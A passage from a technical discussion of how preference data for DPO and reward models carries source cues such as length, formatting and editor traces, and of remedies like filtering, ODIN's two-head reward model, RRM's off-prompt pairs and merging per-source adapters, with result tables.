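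The advantage of edits over judged pairs is less certain because it depends on the training loss. With DPO, the edits did no better than judged pairs of Llama's own answers. They did better than those pairs with APO-zero, where the best single checkpoint gained 7.65 points on the June test, and by a smaller margin with KTO-pair. A developer who plans to use ordinary DPO therefore has little reason to use edits if a good judge is available.

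A model that edits answers leaves traces in them, as a model that rewrites them does. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table, but also adds a line calling the city a culinary capital. Llama's answers grew by 966 characters after DPO on the edited pairs, compared with 341 after DPO on its own judged answers. The edited answers were also much less likely under Llama than the originals, which gives a learner another way to distinguish them from the originals.

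A remedy would be to have the editor revise both answers. One call would fix the mistake, and the other would make changes of a similar size but leave the mistake in place. Both answers would then show the editor's habits, and a source classifier could test whether any remaining trace of the source predicts the label.

Editing can also produce the rejected answer instead of the chosen one. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) used GPT-4V to insert errors into 17,000 correct answers about images. The editor's habits then appear in the rejected answers, so training would teach the model to avoid them. That may be less harmful than teaching it to imitate them, but the inserted errors may not resemble the ones the model makes.

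### Filtering by length and format

Developers can avoid rewriting answers by filtering out pairs whose answers differ too much in some visible way. For differences in length, the limit was 100 tokens for Olmo 3, and Wei and colleagues used a limit of 25%. With either limit, the developer should check how often the longer answer is the chosen one among the remaining pairs.

A filter has to be thorough because very little biased data is enough to shift a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every pair that contained bold type or lists from a filtered UltraFeedback dataset. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer always labeled as chosen. The table shows how often the resulting reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind.

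| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong bias because nothing but formatting could explain the label. In ordinary pairs, formatting is only one of many differences that could explain it. Minimal edits can also create a bias, because when two answers are nearly identical, any trace the editor leaves is one of the few differences a reward model can learn from.

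In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold type or lists, which removed 57% of the dataset. The bias disappeared, but the reward model became less accurate in all four categories of RewardBench, even when they excluded the test pairs in which formatting could have influenced the result.

| Training | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
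|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate score for formatting | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The loss of data probably explains the drop, though deleting a random 57% of the pairs would have tested this. The filter was also stricter than necessary. Bullets predict the label only if they are more common in the chosen answers or in the rejected ones, so a developer can keep pairs in which both answers have them.

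Filtering can only remove differences that someone thought to measure. Wang and colleagues matched answer lengths and deleted stray markers in their safety data but saw no clear benefit, probably because subtler differences between the sources remained.

### Changing what training rewards

The method in the third row of the last table corrects the reward model during training, so it keeps all the data. Such methods differ in how much the developer has to know about the cue.

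#### Length-normalised losses

DPO adds up log-probability changes over every token. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, a 300-token answer gains 3 and a 100-token answer gains 1. Dividing by length gives both answers 0.01, so a long answer no longer gets a larger implicit reward just for having more tokens. A related version of DPO instead subtracts a length penalty from the reward.

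Neither change alters the labels, so if the chosen answer is nearly always the longer one, the model can still lower its loss by making long answers more likely. Curci and colleagues used a length-normalised loss throughout, and training on their fixed pairs still gave poor results, even when length barely predicted the label.

#### A separate score for the cue

*ODIN* gives the reward model two output heads, one for quality and one for length, and applies the ordinary preference loss to the sum of their scores. An extra loss term penalises any correlation between the quality score and the number of tokens, and rewards such a correlation for the length score. The length head therefore learns the part of the label that length explains. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality score.

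The researchers trained reward models on 22,000 pairs from Open Assistant and tested them on separate pairs from the same collection. With two heads, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The method looks less successful when the pairs are separated by which answer is longer:

| Reward model | Chosen answer is longer | Rejected answer is longer |
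|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The quality score still did worse than chance when the better answer was shorter. This may be because the penalty measures the correlation between score and length across many prompts at once. A head could keep this correlation low and still favour the longer answer to each prompt by giving lower scores to both answers on prompts that call for long ones. The preference loss wouldn't discourage this, because adding a constant to both scores in a pair doesn't change the loss. Measuring the correlation between score gaps and length gaps within each pair would prevent it. Some of the remaining difference may also be legitimate, since longer answers are often more complete.

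Zhang and colleagues extended the method to bold type and lists, which are much rarer than differences in length. Many training batches contained no bold type, so the correlation was unstable and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. They raised accuracy back to 98.0% by grouping the formatted examples together and skipping the penalty for other batches.

A developer could replace length with the source's win rate, as Yang and colleagues did to diagnose their EmoPrefer judges. This targets the source directly, so the developer doesn't need to list its habits. But like balancing, it also removes any real differences in quality between sources.

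#### Pairs from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't require naming the cue. For each prompt, it adds training pairs that include answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the prompt is always preferred to one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts are labelled a tie.

In the train example, suppose another prompt asks for a soup recipe, and its chosen answer has bullets while its rejected answer doesn't. Under the first rule, the plain "17:15" ranks above the bulleted recipe as an answer to the train question, which counts against bullets. Under the second rule, the bulleted and plain recipes tie as answers to the train question, so bullets make no difference.

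Each original pair yields 14 extra examples. Liu and colleagues sampled half of these and kept only the ones an ordinary reward model got noticeably wrong, which still increased the dataset from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy improved by 14 points on hard chat and 5 on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. A model trained with DPO on pairs labeled by the new reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% when the ordinary reward model labeled the pairs. Its answers were also 29% shorter.

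They also added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen answers as an artificial cue. When picking the best of several answers, the new reward model selected answers with this opening less often than an ordinary reward model did.

The method can fail to reduce reliance on the source when the pairs are fixed, with A writing every chosen answer and B every rejected one. A reward model could fit all the original and added labels by learning this rule: prefer the answer that fits the prompt; if both fit, prefer A's; if neither does, call it a tie. It would then rely on the source as much as before. Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary training data can't separate a cue from quality when the two are perfectly correlated. Their extra pairs show that A's style is worthless in off-topic answers, but they don't show this for relevant ones.

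Preference pairs can teach a model to judge quality rather than source only if they include relevant answers that break the link between the two, such as a correct answer from model B preferred over a wrong one from model A, or two answers of different quality from the same model. If A is right on 80% of questions and B on 40%, independently of each other, B alone is right on 8%, which gives 80 counterexamples of the first kind per 1,000 questions with an answer key. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write relevant counterexamples based on a predefined list of answer attributes. That language model becomes another source, so patterns in its writing need the same checks as an editor's.

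### Training on each source pair separately

A developer with several fixed source pairs can mix them into one dataset so that no single source difference dominates. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* tested an alternative, Preference Delta Aggregation, which trains a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) on each source pair and then merges the adapters into one.

Each source pair was two sizes of the same model, and the larger one always wrote the chosen answers. The pairs came from Search-R1, Qwen3, AceSearcher and Llama 3.2 for search tasks, and from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 for reasoning. The trained model, Qwen3-8B, was stronger than all of the sources. The table shows its average scores on seven search benchmarks and four reasoning benchmarks.

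| Training data and method | Search | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 72.5 |
| One source pair, average result | 52.4 | 75.1 |
| One source pair, best result | 53.7 | 77.2 |
| All source pairs mixed together | 52.8 | 74.9 |
| Separate adapters, simple average | 56.9 | 76.5 |
| Separate adapters, aligned and averaged | 58.0 | 79.3 |

The last row uses the researchers' own merging method. It splits each adapter's weight changes into factors, rotates them to line up with a reference adapter's factors, and averages them. Merging takes a few seconds and leaves a single adapter, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

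For search, mixed training and separate training used the same pairs and almost the same number of steps, 227 and 225. Training four times as long on the best source pair reached only 54.1. However, separate training fit four adapters instead of one, which gave it more capacity while learning. The researchers also didn't repeat the seven-benchmark averages with different random seeds. On MuSiQue, one of the seven, merged models varied by about 3 points between seeds. The 0.9-point gap between mixed training and the best single pair could easily be chance, but the 5.2-point gap between mixed training and merging is more convincing.

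Averaging adapters trained on different source pairs could reduce the influence of individual sources. The weight changes learned from the four search pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.245. If the changes were equally large, and each consisted of a shared part and a part specific to its source pair and unrelated to the others, the shared part would make up 24.5% of each adapter's squared size. Averaging the four adapters would keep the shared part intact and cut the squared size of the rest to a quarter, raising the shared part to 56% of the total. A model trained on the mixture doesn't go through this averaging, and could learn to recognise each family and apply a different rule to it.

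The researchers offer a different explanation, that merging combines the adapters' skills. The adapter trained on Search-R1 made the model adapt its searches on 89% of test questions but verify what it found on only 5%. With the Qwen3 adapter, the figures were 15% and 76%. Merging the two adapters gave 57% and 61%. The experiments didn't measure reliance on source cues, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

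Merging also can't remove a habit that all the source pairs teach. If every larger model writes longer answers than its smaller relative, the adapters all learn to favor longer answers. The search data had another shared cue, because the researchers discarded badly formatted answers from the larger models but kept those from the smaller ones. Correct formatting is desirable in a search agent, but it also gave every adapter an easy way to predict which answer was chosen.

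#### Choosing which source pairs to include

The researchers' audit against known answers found the size-based labels less reliable for reasoning than for search. It also found that the chosen answers were correct more often than the rejected ones by 14 to 16 percentage points on search but only 6 to 8 points on reasoning. All three reasoning pairs still improved the trained model.

Training a model to prefer a larger model's answers over a smaller one's doesn't always help. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer ZeroSearch 7B's answers over ZeroSearch 3B's lowered its MuSiQue score by 1.3 points. ZeroSearch models learn to search by practising with a language model that imitates a search engine, and the researchers suspect that the two sizes learned different habits because their imitations differed in difficulty. The drop is small compared with the variation between seeds, but pairs from another self-play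 method failed in a similar way.

Separate adapters make such failures easier to catch, since the developer can test each one and leave out any that does harm. Combining weak source pairs also works less well than finding a good one. Merging the two weakest search adapters gave 52.2, better than either alone but below the 53.7 from Search-R1.

These results qualify the advice to pool sources. Mixing the search pairs did slightly better than a typical single pair and slightly worse than the best, while mixing the reasoning pairs did no better than a typical one. But unlike in a judged pool such as UltraFeedback, each model in the mixture still wrote only chosen answers or only rejected ones, so a learner that recognised the models could predict every label, as it could with Curci and colleagues' nine unjudged models.

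A developer with a reliable judge should pool answers from several models, so that each model's answers appear among both the chosen and the rejected. Without a reliable judge, it is better to train a separate adapter on each source pair, test the adapters, and merge those that help.
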